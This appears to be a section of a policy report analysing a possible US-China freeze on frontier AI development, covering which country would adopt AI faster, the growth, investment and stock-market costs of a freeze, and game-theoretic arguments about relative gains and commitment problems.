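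These are goals, and the main one would be a poor measure of success. Terminals include devices such as phones and computers, so China could get close to 70% as people replaced old phones, even if most firms didn't change how they work.

*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding 2023), testimony to a Senate committee, contains the most systematic comparison of the two countries' capacity to adopt technology, though its data mostly predate the current wave of AI.

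| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using cloud computing, 2018 | Over 85% | Less than half the American rate |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 159 | 29 |
| Average world ranking on innovation indicators, 2020 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Average world ranking on adoption indicators, 2020 | 26.9 | 47.2 |

China ranked almost level with the United States in innovation but about twenty places behind it in adoption. Ding called this a "diffusion deficit". He also wrote that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and factory software, but his sources were from 2019 and 2020, and China has since pushed hardest in manufacturing.

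Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are more interested in using AI throughout the economy than in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most mental work. Chinese developers have made their models cheap to run, partly because they are short of chips. Many models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and some store their numbers less precisely. Lower running costs could help close what Ding in 2023 called China's "implementation gap", the difficulty of making language models affordable for small businesses.

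China is also trying to put AI into machines. Chan reports that Unitree, a Chinese company, made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are testing humanoid robots on assembly lines. That output is tiny compared with China's manufacturing workforce, and it doesn't show how many robots are in use. Chen thinks humanoid robots could follow the same path as Chinese solar panels and electric cars, with falling prices and more factories than the market needs. But the robots first need better hands and models that understand physical space, which may take five to ten years. American companies lead in driverless cars and in models for robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to match China's scale of manufacturing.

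Energy is probably a Chinese strength. JPMorganChase lists China's vast energy infrastructure among the reasons it is a formidable competitor in AI. Cheap power lowers the cost of running AI, but some of China's power goes to compensating for weaker chips. Huawei links many of these chips into large systems that perform well but use electricity less efficiently than American equivalents. Cheap power also can't make up for a shortage of chips.

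American companies have better models and far more computing power for running them. In October 2025, Ding considered the United States well placed to win the contest over adoption. In January, he said the Trump administration had done much more harm than good to the country's long-term capacity for adoption, although its AI plan recognised slow adoption as the main bottleneck. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the two countries are moving in different directions, with China stressing deployment, but argues that this contrast obscures how capable each is of spreading the technology.

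### Numbers that do not compare

Surveys of AI use can give very different results for the same economy. An economy might have ten large firms with 1,000 workers each and 90 small firms with ten each. If all the large firms and none of the small ones used AI, and a fifth of the workers in the large firms used it themselves, a survey of firms would put adoption at 10%. A survey of workers would find that 18% used AI and 92% worked for a firm that used it. Comparing an American survey of firms with a Chinese survey of workers would therefore be almost useless for judging which country was ahead.

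Model downloads are a poor measure of adoption in China. Chan notes that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, but many of the users are abroad. For example, Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which is a success for Alibaba but also an example of American adoption. Robot counts are a weak measure of adoption too, because a humanoid on trial and a welding arm that runs all day each count as one machine.

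### How power could shift under a frozen gap

Suppose the best American model cuts the cost of any task it is used for by 30% and the best Chinese model cuts it by 25%. These figures are invented, and the freeze holds both constant. A country's overall saving is its model's saving multiplied by the share of its work that uses AI.

| | US work using AI | US overall saving | Chinese work using AI | Chinese overall saving |
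|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of freeze | 20% | 6% | 15% | 3.75% |
| Three years later | 30% | 9% | 40% | 10% |

China saves more than the United States in percentage terms once the share of its work done with AI is more than 1.2 times the American share. To match the American saving in total, it would need about 1.85 times the American share, because its economy produces only 65% as much. In the example, China reaches only 1.33 times, so the United States still saves more in total, but its advantage shrinks by about 30%.

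During a freeze, the United States could therefore keep its lead in models but lose economic power relative to China, or China could stay behind in models and fall further behind in adoption, without either country breaking the agreement.

A freeze might itself speed up adoption, because firms could adapt their work to models that were not about to become obsolete. But it would also hold back the new abilities that bring AI into new kinds of work. Chen considers adoption the "end game", but thinks breakthroughs at the frontier are arguably the most important influence on it. His example is a model of the physical world, which would solve problems of perception and control that now hold back humanoid robots. If a freeze covered such models, China would lose part of the advantage it hopes to gain from its factories. Chinese negotiators might therefore want an exemption for robotics.

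### A short lead that decides everything

Many people in American national security circles expect a short race to AGI, with the winner gaining a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. If they are right, slow gains in productivity hardly matter. Ding does not rule out this view, since he limits his argument to economic growth and accepts that innovation may deserve priority in assessing military power.

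Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a frontier lead is temporary because knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed almost nothing about how it had built the model. But the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. They acknowledge that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, which they attribute to industrial capacity and practical know-how that rivals cannot easily copy. AI knowledge might now leak more slowly than it did with o1, since American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning and withhold some models.

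Automated research is the best argument for the sprint. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead, because returns tend to diminish and hardware and energy would limit progress. They expect rivals to catch up soon after their own systems begin improving themselves. But even a temporary lead could become very large. If models gain one point of capability a month, a country six months behind trails by six points, and that gap grows to 30 points if automation raises the pace to five points a month.

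Whether a lead of months would be decisive depends on what the leader could do in that time. Arbel and Tokson contend that lasting victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so even an AI that excelled at hacking might not be able to disable them. Researchers disagree about how long this protection would last. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance. A government might also act on fear alone. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made.

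The sprint argument is mostly about abilities that no country has yet, and a full freeze would keep both countries from acquiring them if it held. The argument is therefore a better reason to worry about breakouts, and about research that continues under a training-only freeze, than to ignore adoption. During a full freeze, a short lead could be decisive only through existing models.

Existing models matter most in hacking. A small team with one superior model can attack many targets without wide adoption, and American models were well ahead in 2026 tests. But that advantage should fade if the models stop improving, because defenders would have years to find and repair the flaws those models could exploit. How quickly they did so would depend on how many hospitals, banks and power companies adopted AI for defence. Adoption matters for weapons too. Ding points out that a military can be first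 to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its branches. A country with better targeting software would also need enough drones to carry it.

### Which country would adopt faster

The United States would probably start ahead in office work and software. It has more chips for running AI, and companies could move some of them from training to serving customers. American firms can also choose between their own country's models and cheap Chinese ones. China has a better chance of gaining in manufacturing, where its suppliers are close together and local officials have targets to meet.

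Government targets may not take AI far beyond the richest areas, though. Ding judges the success of adoption by whether breakthroughs reach small and medium-sized businesses in places like Iowa or Qinghai, an inland Chinese province. Chen says a few developed cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, account for the overwhelming majority of China's AI firms and investment. If AI use stays similarly concentrated, impressive factories in Shenzhen will do little for national productivity.

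Before a freeze began, the two governments or an independent institute could start surveying firms of the same sizes and industries in both countries every six months, asking what share of working hours involves AI. Faster growth in that share among small Chinese firms outside the main cities would be strong evidence that China was gaining. It would also be strong evidence if productivity rose faster in the Chinese industries that used AI most than in those that used it least, and the difference was larger than in the United States. Robot production, downloads and the AI Plus penetration rate could all rise without either of these changes.

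Current evidence does not support a confident prediction that China would win the adoption contest. China's programme is more ambitious than the American one, but China was well behind in the older data, and the newer data mainly cover plans and production. Even a five-year freeze would be short compared with the four decades that electricity took to raise American productivity. Unless AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies, most of the contest would come after the freeze.

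## The growth, investment and stock-market value the United States would put at risk

A freeze could keep the United States ahead of China and still cost it a great deal. Estimates of the cost tend to mix three losses: output that arrives later, investment that companies cancel, and lower share prices. Adding these together overstates the damage because they overlap.

### Counting each loss once

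A share price is roughly what investors will pay today for a company's future profits, and they pay less for profits that are further away. Suppose investors expect AI to earn a company an extra $100 million every year from next year on, and they discount future money at 10% a year. Those profits add $1 billion to the company's market value. If a freeze postpones them by two years, they add only $826 million, a loss of $174 million.

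The two missing years of profit, discounted in the same way, are worth $91 million and $83 million, which also adds up to $174 million. Listing the lost profits and the fall in market value as separate costs therefore counts the same loss twice. Profits are also part of GDP, so an estimate of lost output already includes most of them.

Lost investment also overlaps with lost output. A data centre uses up chips, labour and electricity, and is worth building only for what it will later produce. If a company cancels one, the country loses that later output but keeps the resources, which other industries can use. The cancelled spending is a further loss only while those resources sit idle, as when electricians cannot find other work.

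The long-run cost of a freeze is therefore the output it delays. Cancelled investment and falling share prices matter mainly in the short run, because they could cause a recession.

### How much AI might add to output

The economist Daron Acemoglu has made one of the lowest well-known estimates of how much AI will raise productivity. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplies the share of work that AI takes over by the average cost saving on that work. AI could help with tasks that make up about 20% of American work, measured by economic value, and he expects companies to find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. With an average cost saving of about 14%, productivity rises by only 0.66% over the decade.

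Goldman Sachs was far more optimistic in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). It estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of current work and that most displaced workers would find other jobs. American productivity would then grow almost 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years, leaving productivity about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. The two estimates differ mainly in how much work AI takes over and how quickly.

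Neither measures what the United States would give up under a freeze. Both start from what AI could do, or seemed about to do, in 2023, but companies could keep using much better models during a freeze. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) is more relevant. It estimates, based on 100,000 conversations, that the models of that time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over a decade if use became universal. The estimate leaves out the time people spend checking the model's work outside the conversation, and Anthropic sells these models. But even half that gain would be large, and no freeze design would stop it.

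The highest estimates concern AI that does not exist yet. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) examines whether the world economy could grow by 30% a year once AI can replace human workers in nearly all jobs, including research. If such growth is possible, a freeze would postpone it, along with the systems that supporters of a freeze consider most dangerous.

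Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, attributes about a third of recent American growth to AI, according to CNA's *October dive for AI-related shares tests broader US stock market's resilience* (2026). The figure measures data-centre construction and extra spending by people whose shares have risen, so it does not show that AI has made other companies more productive.

### The price of a two-year delay

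Suppose better AI models would eventually raise GDP by 5%, after which the gain would level off. If a full freeze makes the whole gain arrive two years late, the United States loses 5% of GDP for two years, or 10% of one year's GDP. American GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so the loss is about $3.2 trillion.

The total loss is the same if the gain builds up gradually. If the gain grows by half a percentage point a year for ten years, a two-year delay leaves GDP one percentage point lower for most of that decade than it would have been, and the total is still 10% of a year's GDP. In general, a gain of G that arrives D years late costs G × D, ignoring economic growth and the lower value of future money.

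A freeze would not delay the part of the gain that existing models can deliver. If that part is a share e of the total, the cost falls to G × D × (1 − e). The table assumes, for illustration, that e is 60%.

| Eventual gain in GDP | Cost of a two-year delay to all of it | Cost if existing models deliver 60% on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66% (Acemoglu's productivity estimate) | 1.3% of a year's GDP | 0.5% |
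| 5% (example) | 10% | 4% |
| 16% (Goldman Sachs's estimate) | 32% | 13% |

The 60% share reduces the cost in the middle row from $3.2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. Nobody knows the right percentage, but it should be higher for office work, where firms have barely begun to use the AI they can already buy, than for robotics, where current models fall short.

The length of the delay is also uncertain. In Gan's model the delay is shorter than the pause, but it could be longer if investors stopped funding data centres. A training-only freeze would cost less than a full freeze because models would keep improving.

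The formula doesn't apply if AI permanently raises the growth rate. If AI raised growth by one percentage point, a two-year delay would leave GDP about 2% lower in every later year, and the total loss would keep rising. If AI raised growth from 2% to 30% a year, the delay would leave GDP about 38% lower than it would otherwise have been. The cost of a freeze therefore depends much more on whether Davidson's scenario is realistic than on whether Acemoglu or Goldman Sachs is right about ordinary automation.

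### Data centres and economic growth

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the biggest investors in data centres, expected in January 2026 to make capital investments of at least $640 billion that year. After first-quarter results, their plans totalled about $725 billion, which Tom's Hardware reported was 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) put the total at $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October, when Microsoft lowered its forecast because of late deliveries. Adding two more companies brings expected AI spending above $850 billion, according to 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg analysis.

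These sums are larger than the amount the spending adds to American GDP. Statisticians count investment in GDP but subtract imports, and many of the most expensive parts come from abroad, including chips made in Taiwan. Data centres that American companies build in other countries add little to American GDP. Growth depends on how much investment rises from one year to the next, so spending that holds steady, even at a very high level, contributes nothing to it.

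The four companies' spending is on course to rise by about $320 billion in 2026, or 1% of GDP. If half of their spending goes on imports or foreign sites, that rise adds about half a percentage point to growth. The next table applies the same assumption to 2027.

| Spending by the four companies in 2027 | Change from about $730 billion in 2026 | Effect on American growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | Up $270 billion | Adds 0.4 points |
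| $730 billion | None | None |
| $410 billion, as in 2025 | Down $320 billion | Subtracts 0.5 points |

The first row is close to what forecasters expect. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027. If a freeze cut spending back to its 2025 level, growth would be almost a percentage point lower than in the first row. That could turn slow growth into a recession, though the effect on growth would end once spending stopped falling. Lower interest rates and other construction could offset some of the lost growth.

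### Borrowed money

The four companies now spend nearly all their operating cash on this investment. In the first nine months of 2026, they invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion of operating cash, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they had $144.3 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that in the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than they took in, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over.

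Borrowing covers much of what the companies' own cash cannot. By 12 October, technology companies had issued $296 billion of investment-grade bonds, which lenders consider fairly safe. Only the finance industry had issued more. Riskier companies are borrowing too. Technology's share of high-yield bonds, which pay more because default is more likely, is at a record 19.7%, according to 凤凰网. TeraWulf, Applied Digital and other data-centre developers had sold more than $43 billion of these bonds by mid-October.

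A freeze would affect these borrowers differently. Microsoft could cut its investment and repay its debts with income from its other businesses. A small developer that had borrowed to build one site for an AI company would depend on that company still wanting the site. If the company withdrew, the developer might default and its lenders would lose money. Estimates of lost output would not include this risk, which is one reason a freeze without warning could do more harm than one that began after a year's notice.

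### How much of the spending is for training

A freeze's effect on investment depends on how computing power is divided between building better models and serving customers. Companies rarely publish this split. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models.

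A training-only freeze would therefore directly stop only a small part of such a company's computing, since most experiments would fit under all but the lowest caps. A full freeze could stop most of it. But the estimate is two years old and describes one laboratory. The share of computing used for research is probably lower now that many more people use AI, and much lower for a company like Amazon, which rents computers to thousands of businesses.

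Companies could use the freed chips to serve users. If half of a laboratory's chips go to research, a full freeze would double its capacity for users. If demand doubled every year, users would need all of those chips after about a year, and the laboratory would then have to buy more. If demand took three years to double, the laboratory might buy hardly any new chips during that time. With OpenAI's 2024 split between research and serving users, capacity for users would grow 3.5-fold, and demand would have to double about 1.8 times to fill it.

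This helps explain why analysts gave different answers in September 2026, when AI executives called for a slowdown. Joel Brookhart of the research company SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in growth, because companies could keep serving customers with existing models (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson predicted that if progress slowed, cloud companies would "all stop building data centers" and use what they had (Roytburg, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). Both could be right for a while, because sales could rise while orders for new chips fell.

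A unilateral slowdown would be worse for American companies. As Chinese models caught up, some customers would switch to them, and American laboratories might never find enough users for the chips they had taken off research.

### From share prices to shopping

Shareholders have invested heavily in AI. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counts 41 AI-related companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, including eight utilities and four makers of heavy equipment. Together, the 41 companies made up 48.68% of the index's value on 11 October.

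The share has probably dropped since then. The technology sector's share of the index fell from 38% at the beginning of November to a little over 35% after the sharp drop on 5 November, according to CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026). That sector excludes Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, so it understates AI's importance. A share in the mid-40s is a reasonable guess for Bianco's group.

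When share prices fall, shareholders feel poorer and spend less. In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021) compared American counties where residents owned different amounts of stock, and estimated that people spend about three cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock-market wealth. A freeze that cut the value of AI-linked companies by 30% might reduce spending as follows.

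| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the S&P 500, judging from Nvidia's $5 trillion and 8% share | $63 trillion |
| AI-linked companies, at 45% | $28 trillion |
| A 30% fall | $8.5 trillion |
| Part that American households bear, directly or through funds, at 60% | $5.1 trillion |
| Lower spending each year, at three cents in the dollar | $150 billion |

The last figure is about 0.5% of GDP, which is serious but less than 2% of the $8.5 trillion that would appear in the headlines. The 30% and 60% figures are assumptions. The effect would take a year or two to build up, and rich households, which own most shares, can often keep spending when share prices fall.

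Workers with pensions have a stake too. The Equable Institute, which studies American pension funds, found that a group of large funds had 9% to 11% of their assets in AI-focused companies, according to CNA's *AI selloff has investors scrambling to measure their true exposure*. A 30% fall in the value of those holdings would cost such a fund about 3% of its assets, not counting losses on any private investments or bonds. If the fund has promised fixed pensions, the employer or taxpayers may have to cover the loss.

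### What share prices have done so far

Markets have reacted to several events that resemble part of a freeze. The first came on 27 January 2025, when a cheap reasoning model from DeepSeek made investors worry that Nvidia might sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer of them. Nvidia lost 17% of its value, almost $600 billion, in one day, and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%.

That event is a good argument against treating a fall in market value as a loss to the country. DeepSeek had shown that AI could be cheaper, which was good news for nearly everyone who wanted to use it. Nvidia's shareholders lost money because customers might need fewer of its chips. The Dow Jones index, which had fewer technology companies, rose that day, and Nvidia regained about 9% the next.

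| Date | News about AI | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap model | −17% | −1.5% | High valuations, a tariff threat against Colombia |
| 14 September 2026 | Executives call for a slowdown | −3.4% | −0.5% | Oil prices, bond yields, an expected rise in interest rates |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training | +1.7% | −0.8% | Bond yields, oil prices, Nvidia's plan to buy back shares |
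| 5 November 2026 | Elections raise fears of limits on data centres | −9.3% | −4.4% | Borrowing costs, high valuations |

On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, an index of chip companies fell 5.9%. But more S&P 500 stocks rose than fell, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday, software companies whose shares had fallen because investors feared competition from AI, gained between 4% and 7.4%. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning, presumably because investors thought these companies might spend less on chips.

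Even the losses that day had more than one cause. Higher bond yields make shares less attractive, and the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly passed 5%. Traders also saw a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a slowdown. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) notes that Altman had also said OpenAI would probably wait until the next year to sell shares to the public, which would delay a payout to SoftBank.

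A week later, the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, closed at a record high, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026). Oil prices and bond yields had fallen by then, so the recovery does not prove that investors had stopped worrying about a slowdown.

OpenAI paused training in late September, but no other company took part. Chip shares fell early on 28 September, and International Business Times' *Dow Slides Early as Trump Rejects Iran Deal* linked the fall to fears that slower training would reduce demand. Nvidia ended the day up, after its board authorised another $150 billion of share buybacks. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump* (2026) attributed the market's overall fall to oil prices and bond yields, which were at their highest since 2007.

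The largest fall followed the midterm elections in November, when Democrats won many governorships and investors feared that states would halt data-centre construction. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the biggest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, lost $2.5 trillion in value in a day. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that pauses could put about 30% of the data-centre capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). Shares had already been falling for a month because of disappointing results and the cost of borrowing, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that the coverage did not establish that the election was the only cause.

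The market fell about nine times as far over the threat to construction as it had over the calls to slow model development. This suggests that a training-only freeze would hurt share prices less than one that also limited data-centre construction. Another possible explanation is that investors did not believe the September calls. Luria pointed out that the laboratories had announced no moratorium on training, and said that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down".

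Nobody can work out the cost of a real freeze from these falls without knowing how much more likely investors thought it had become. If the S&P 500 fell 0.5% because they raised the chance of a freeze by five percentage points, they expected a freeze to cut the index by about 10%. If they raised it by only one point, they expected a cut of about 50%. If oil and interest rates caused most of the fall, the expected cut was much smaller in both cases.

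### The comparison with no freeze

Share prices could fall sharply without a freeze. Capital Economics, a forecasting company, expects an AI bubble to burst in 2027 and the S&P 500 to drop by more than 20% by the end of that year, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. If that forecast is right, a freeze that began just before the crash would get the blame for losses investors would have suffered anyway.

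Technology valuations have already fallen. In October 2025, investors paid more than 32 times the next year's expected earnings for American technology shares. On 5 November 2026 they paid 17.1 times, less than for the market as a whole, so there may be less of a bubble for a freeze to burst. The four big data-centre companies lost almost $900 billion in value after their third-quarter results, because of rising costs and slower growth in Google's search business.

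A mutual freeze might even make some companies more profitable. A laboratory that stops paying for the next model expects to lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If all of them had to stop, each could sell its best model for longer and save the cost of replacing it. Luria compares this to Amazon after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged because it built fewer warehouses and kept using the ones it had. Chipmakers would lose some of what the laboratories saved, so Microsoft's shareholders might gain at the expense of Nvidia's.

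Competition could also eliminate the benefit. If every laboratory sold a frozen model of similar quality, they might cut prices until little profit remained, which would help customers but not shareholders. If only the leading companies slowed, rivals could use the time to catch up, as the technology analyst Dan Ives pointed out in September.

The largest possible benefit of a freeze is preventing an accident. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI concedes that its proposed halt would mean forgoing useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. It considers the halt worthwhile because many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%.

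A freeze could pay for itself even if the disaster it guarded against were less extreme. If the freeze costs 4% of a year's GDP, as in the earlier example, and a disaster would cost one full year's GDP, the freeze breaks even if it reduces the chance of that disaster by four percentage points. For a disaster that would cost ten years' GDP, a reduction of 0.4 points is enough. But a two-year freeze in which nobody learned to make AI safer would postpone the risk without lowering it.

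MIRI also thinks a halt might have to last for decades. On the same assumptions, a 20-year freeze would cost 40% of a year's GDP, ten times as much as a two-year freeze, and would need to reduce the chance of the ten-year disaster by four percentage points to break even.

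## Weighing relative position against absolute gains

A government deciding whether to join a freeze can consider what its own country would gain or lose, which political scientists call absolute gains, and whether its rival would gain more, which they call relative gains. They have argued since the 1980s about how much each matters to states. Concern for relative position gives the United States and China opposing interests in a freeze, even if a shared danger gives both a reason to stop.

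### Grieco's formula

The dispute starts from anarchy, which here means that no authority above states can make them keep their promises. Neoliberal institutionalists argue that states can cooperate anyway, because they deal with each other repeatedly. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each country loses 1 in a round if both cooperate and 5 if neither does, so it loses 3 over three rounds of cooperation and 15 over three rounds of conflict.

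Realists are more pessimistic. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that institutionalists had misunderstood anarchy. A partner that gains more today may be a stronger opponent tomorrow, so a state may refuse an agreement that would have made it better off. Grieco expressed this as a formula for the value a state places on an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state cares about its relative position. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. If k is 1, each unit by which the partner's gain exceeds the state's cancels one unit of the state's own gain. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

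Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, tested Grieco's formula on a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. If k, the weight a state gives to the gap in gains, is 0.7, the first state's utility U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. Because U is positive, the state accepts, even though Grieco expected states to refuse when a partner gained more. Lieshout's larger objection is that Grieco ignores what a state would have without the deal. The alternative to a freeze is a continuing race, so a government should compare U under a freeze with U under a race.

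### When each country would accept

To use invented numbers, suppose both governments expect China to overtake the United States, so that racing would give the United States 100 and China 110. A full freeze that held each country where it stands would give the United States 40 and China 30, plus a safety gain of r each.

The United States values racing at 100 − 10k and the freeze at 40 + r + 10k, so it prefers the freeze when r is above 60 − 20k. China values racing at 110 + 10k and the freeze at 30 + r − 10k, so it prefers the freeze when r is above 80 + 20k.

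If the American lead is growing instead, racing might give China only 70. The United States would then need r above 60 + 20k, and China would need r above 40 − 20k.

| Concern for position (k) | China overtakes: r the US needs | China overtakes: r China needs | US lead widens: r the US needs | US lead widens: r China needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
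| 2 | 20 | 120 | 100 | 0 |

A freeze needs both countries to agree, so it depends on whichever one requires more to accept. Concern for relative position raises that requirement, because it makes the country that would lose ground under a freeze more reluctant. If China expects to overtake the United States, Beijing is harder to persuade. The measurements from late 2026 better fit the case in which the American lead would grow without a freeze, and if both governments believed them, Washington would be harder to persuade.

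If k is very large, only the gap between the countries matters, so no freeze can suit both. The same is true under the timing rule based on expected gaps. An agreement needs either a gain that both countries share or compensation for the country that loses position.

A country can lose by agreeing to keep things as they are. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* gives the example of the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a line that China had largely imposed. India benefited from better relations, but it got less territory than it wanted. A full freeze would put China in a similar position if it believed it was about to catch up.

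### Paying for lost position

Compensation can solve the problem in the example. If China expects to overtake, with k at 1 and r at 75, the United States would accept the freeze but China would not, because it needs 100. If the United States gave China benefits worth 10, the freeze would be worth 105 to the United States and 115 to China. Each would have five more than under racing, and China would keep the ten-point advantage it had expected.

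That payment works for any k, as long as r is above 70. Before the safety gain, the freeze leaves the two countries worse off by a total of 140, so they benefit jointly only if the gain is more than 70 each. Concern for relative position would therefore not prevent a jointly beneficial freeze if the countries could pay each other reliably. If the American lead widens, China would have to pay the United States, and r would have to be above 50.

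The design of the freeze can also make agreement easier. Suppose a training-only freeze let China draw level, so that each country received 40 plus r. With k at 1 and China expecting to overtake, China would need r to be above 80 instead of 100, while the United States would need it to be above 50 instead of 40. Terms that gave up some of the American lead would therefore make agreement easier in this case, but harder if Washington expected its lead to widen.

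### Other countries

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) argues that concern for position matters much less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose a deal gives one state 10 and its partner 15, and the state compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. If the partner is its only rival, the state falls 5 behind. If there is a second rival that gains nothing, the rivals gain 7.5 on average and the state comes out 2.5 ahead.

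In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case, and Snidal answered with another proof that did not need them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, still considered Snidal's result dependent on two inaccurate assumptions.

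Even if Snidal's result is correct, it does little to support the case for a freeze. The leading AI developers are nearly all in the United States or China, and Snidal agrees that relative gains impede cooperation between two competitors. A capable third country could even make a freeze harder to maintain. If it stayed outside and kept developing AI, it would gain on both the United States and China, and each would have a reason to leave the freeze to protect its relative position.

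Snidal also finds that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The AI race would not be one if each government thought racing was so dangerous that it would rather stop whenever the other did. Each would then mainly need assurance that the other was stopping.

### Why a state might care about position

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) argues that the two camps made different assumptions about what states want, although the constraints states face could explain the difference. Economists assume that a firm seeks profit whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors, and they explain its behaviour by the market it is in. A state could likewise care only about its own welfare and still fear a rival's gains, because the rival might use them in an attack.

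On this view, k depends on what a lead allows a country to do. It would be low if better models mainly increased sales, and high if a few months' lead could let one country disable the other's weapons. A decisive lead would also undermine the institutionalists' argument from repeated dealings, since a country that loses everything in one round cannot retaliate in the next.

If Powell is right, governments could make a freeze easier by making leads less dangerous. Better defences for power grids and military networks would lower k without changing the gap between the countries' AI models. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about their relative position, so some of that concern might remain even with better defences.

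### The commitment problem

Compensation works only if the country owed it expects to receive it. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that fighting destroys resources, so a settlement would usually leave both sides better off. States may fight anyway because they cannot commit themselves to the settlement. If power is about to shift sharply, the side growing stronger will later want better terms. Powell concludes that the side that is strong for now therefore uses its power while it can.

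Suppose the United States and China are dividing benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. By racing now, the United States could secure 70 a year and leave China 30, but each country would lose 100 in total to the race, leaving them with 600 and 200. Both would do better under an agreement that gave the United States 65 a year and China 35, because they would end up with 650 and 350.

But suppose the agreement also let China catch up within a year, after which it could insist on half. Even if China gave up its entire share in the first year, the United States would receive 100 and then 50 a year for nine years, or 550 in total, so it would do better to race. If China could insist on only 40 a year, the United States would receive 640 and could accept the agreement. The agreement fails in the first case because the shift in power is too large for one year of concessions to make up for.

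Washington would face this problem under a single ceiling that China could reach quickly. Beijing would face it under a full freeze if American chip stocks kept growing faster than China's, because China would have to negotiate the end of the freeze from a weaker position. Moving in small steps could help in either case, since each step would shift less power.

Some forms of compensation make the problem worse. The political scientist James Fearon studied bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights, where a concession strengthens the other side in later disputes. Advanced chips would have the same effect, while money or market access would affect the military balance less directly. Providing compensation in instalments would limit the risk to the country giving it, but the other country might stop training and then receive no further instalments.

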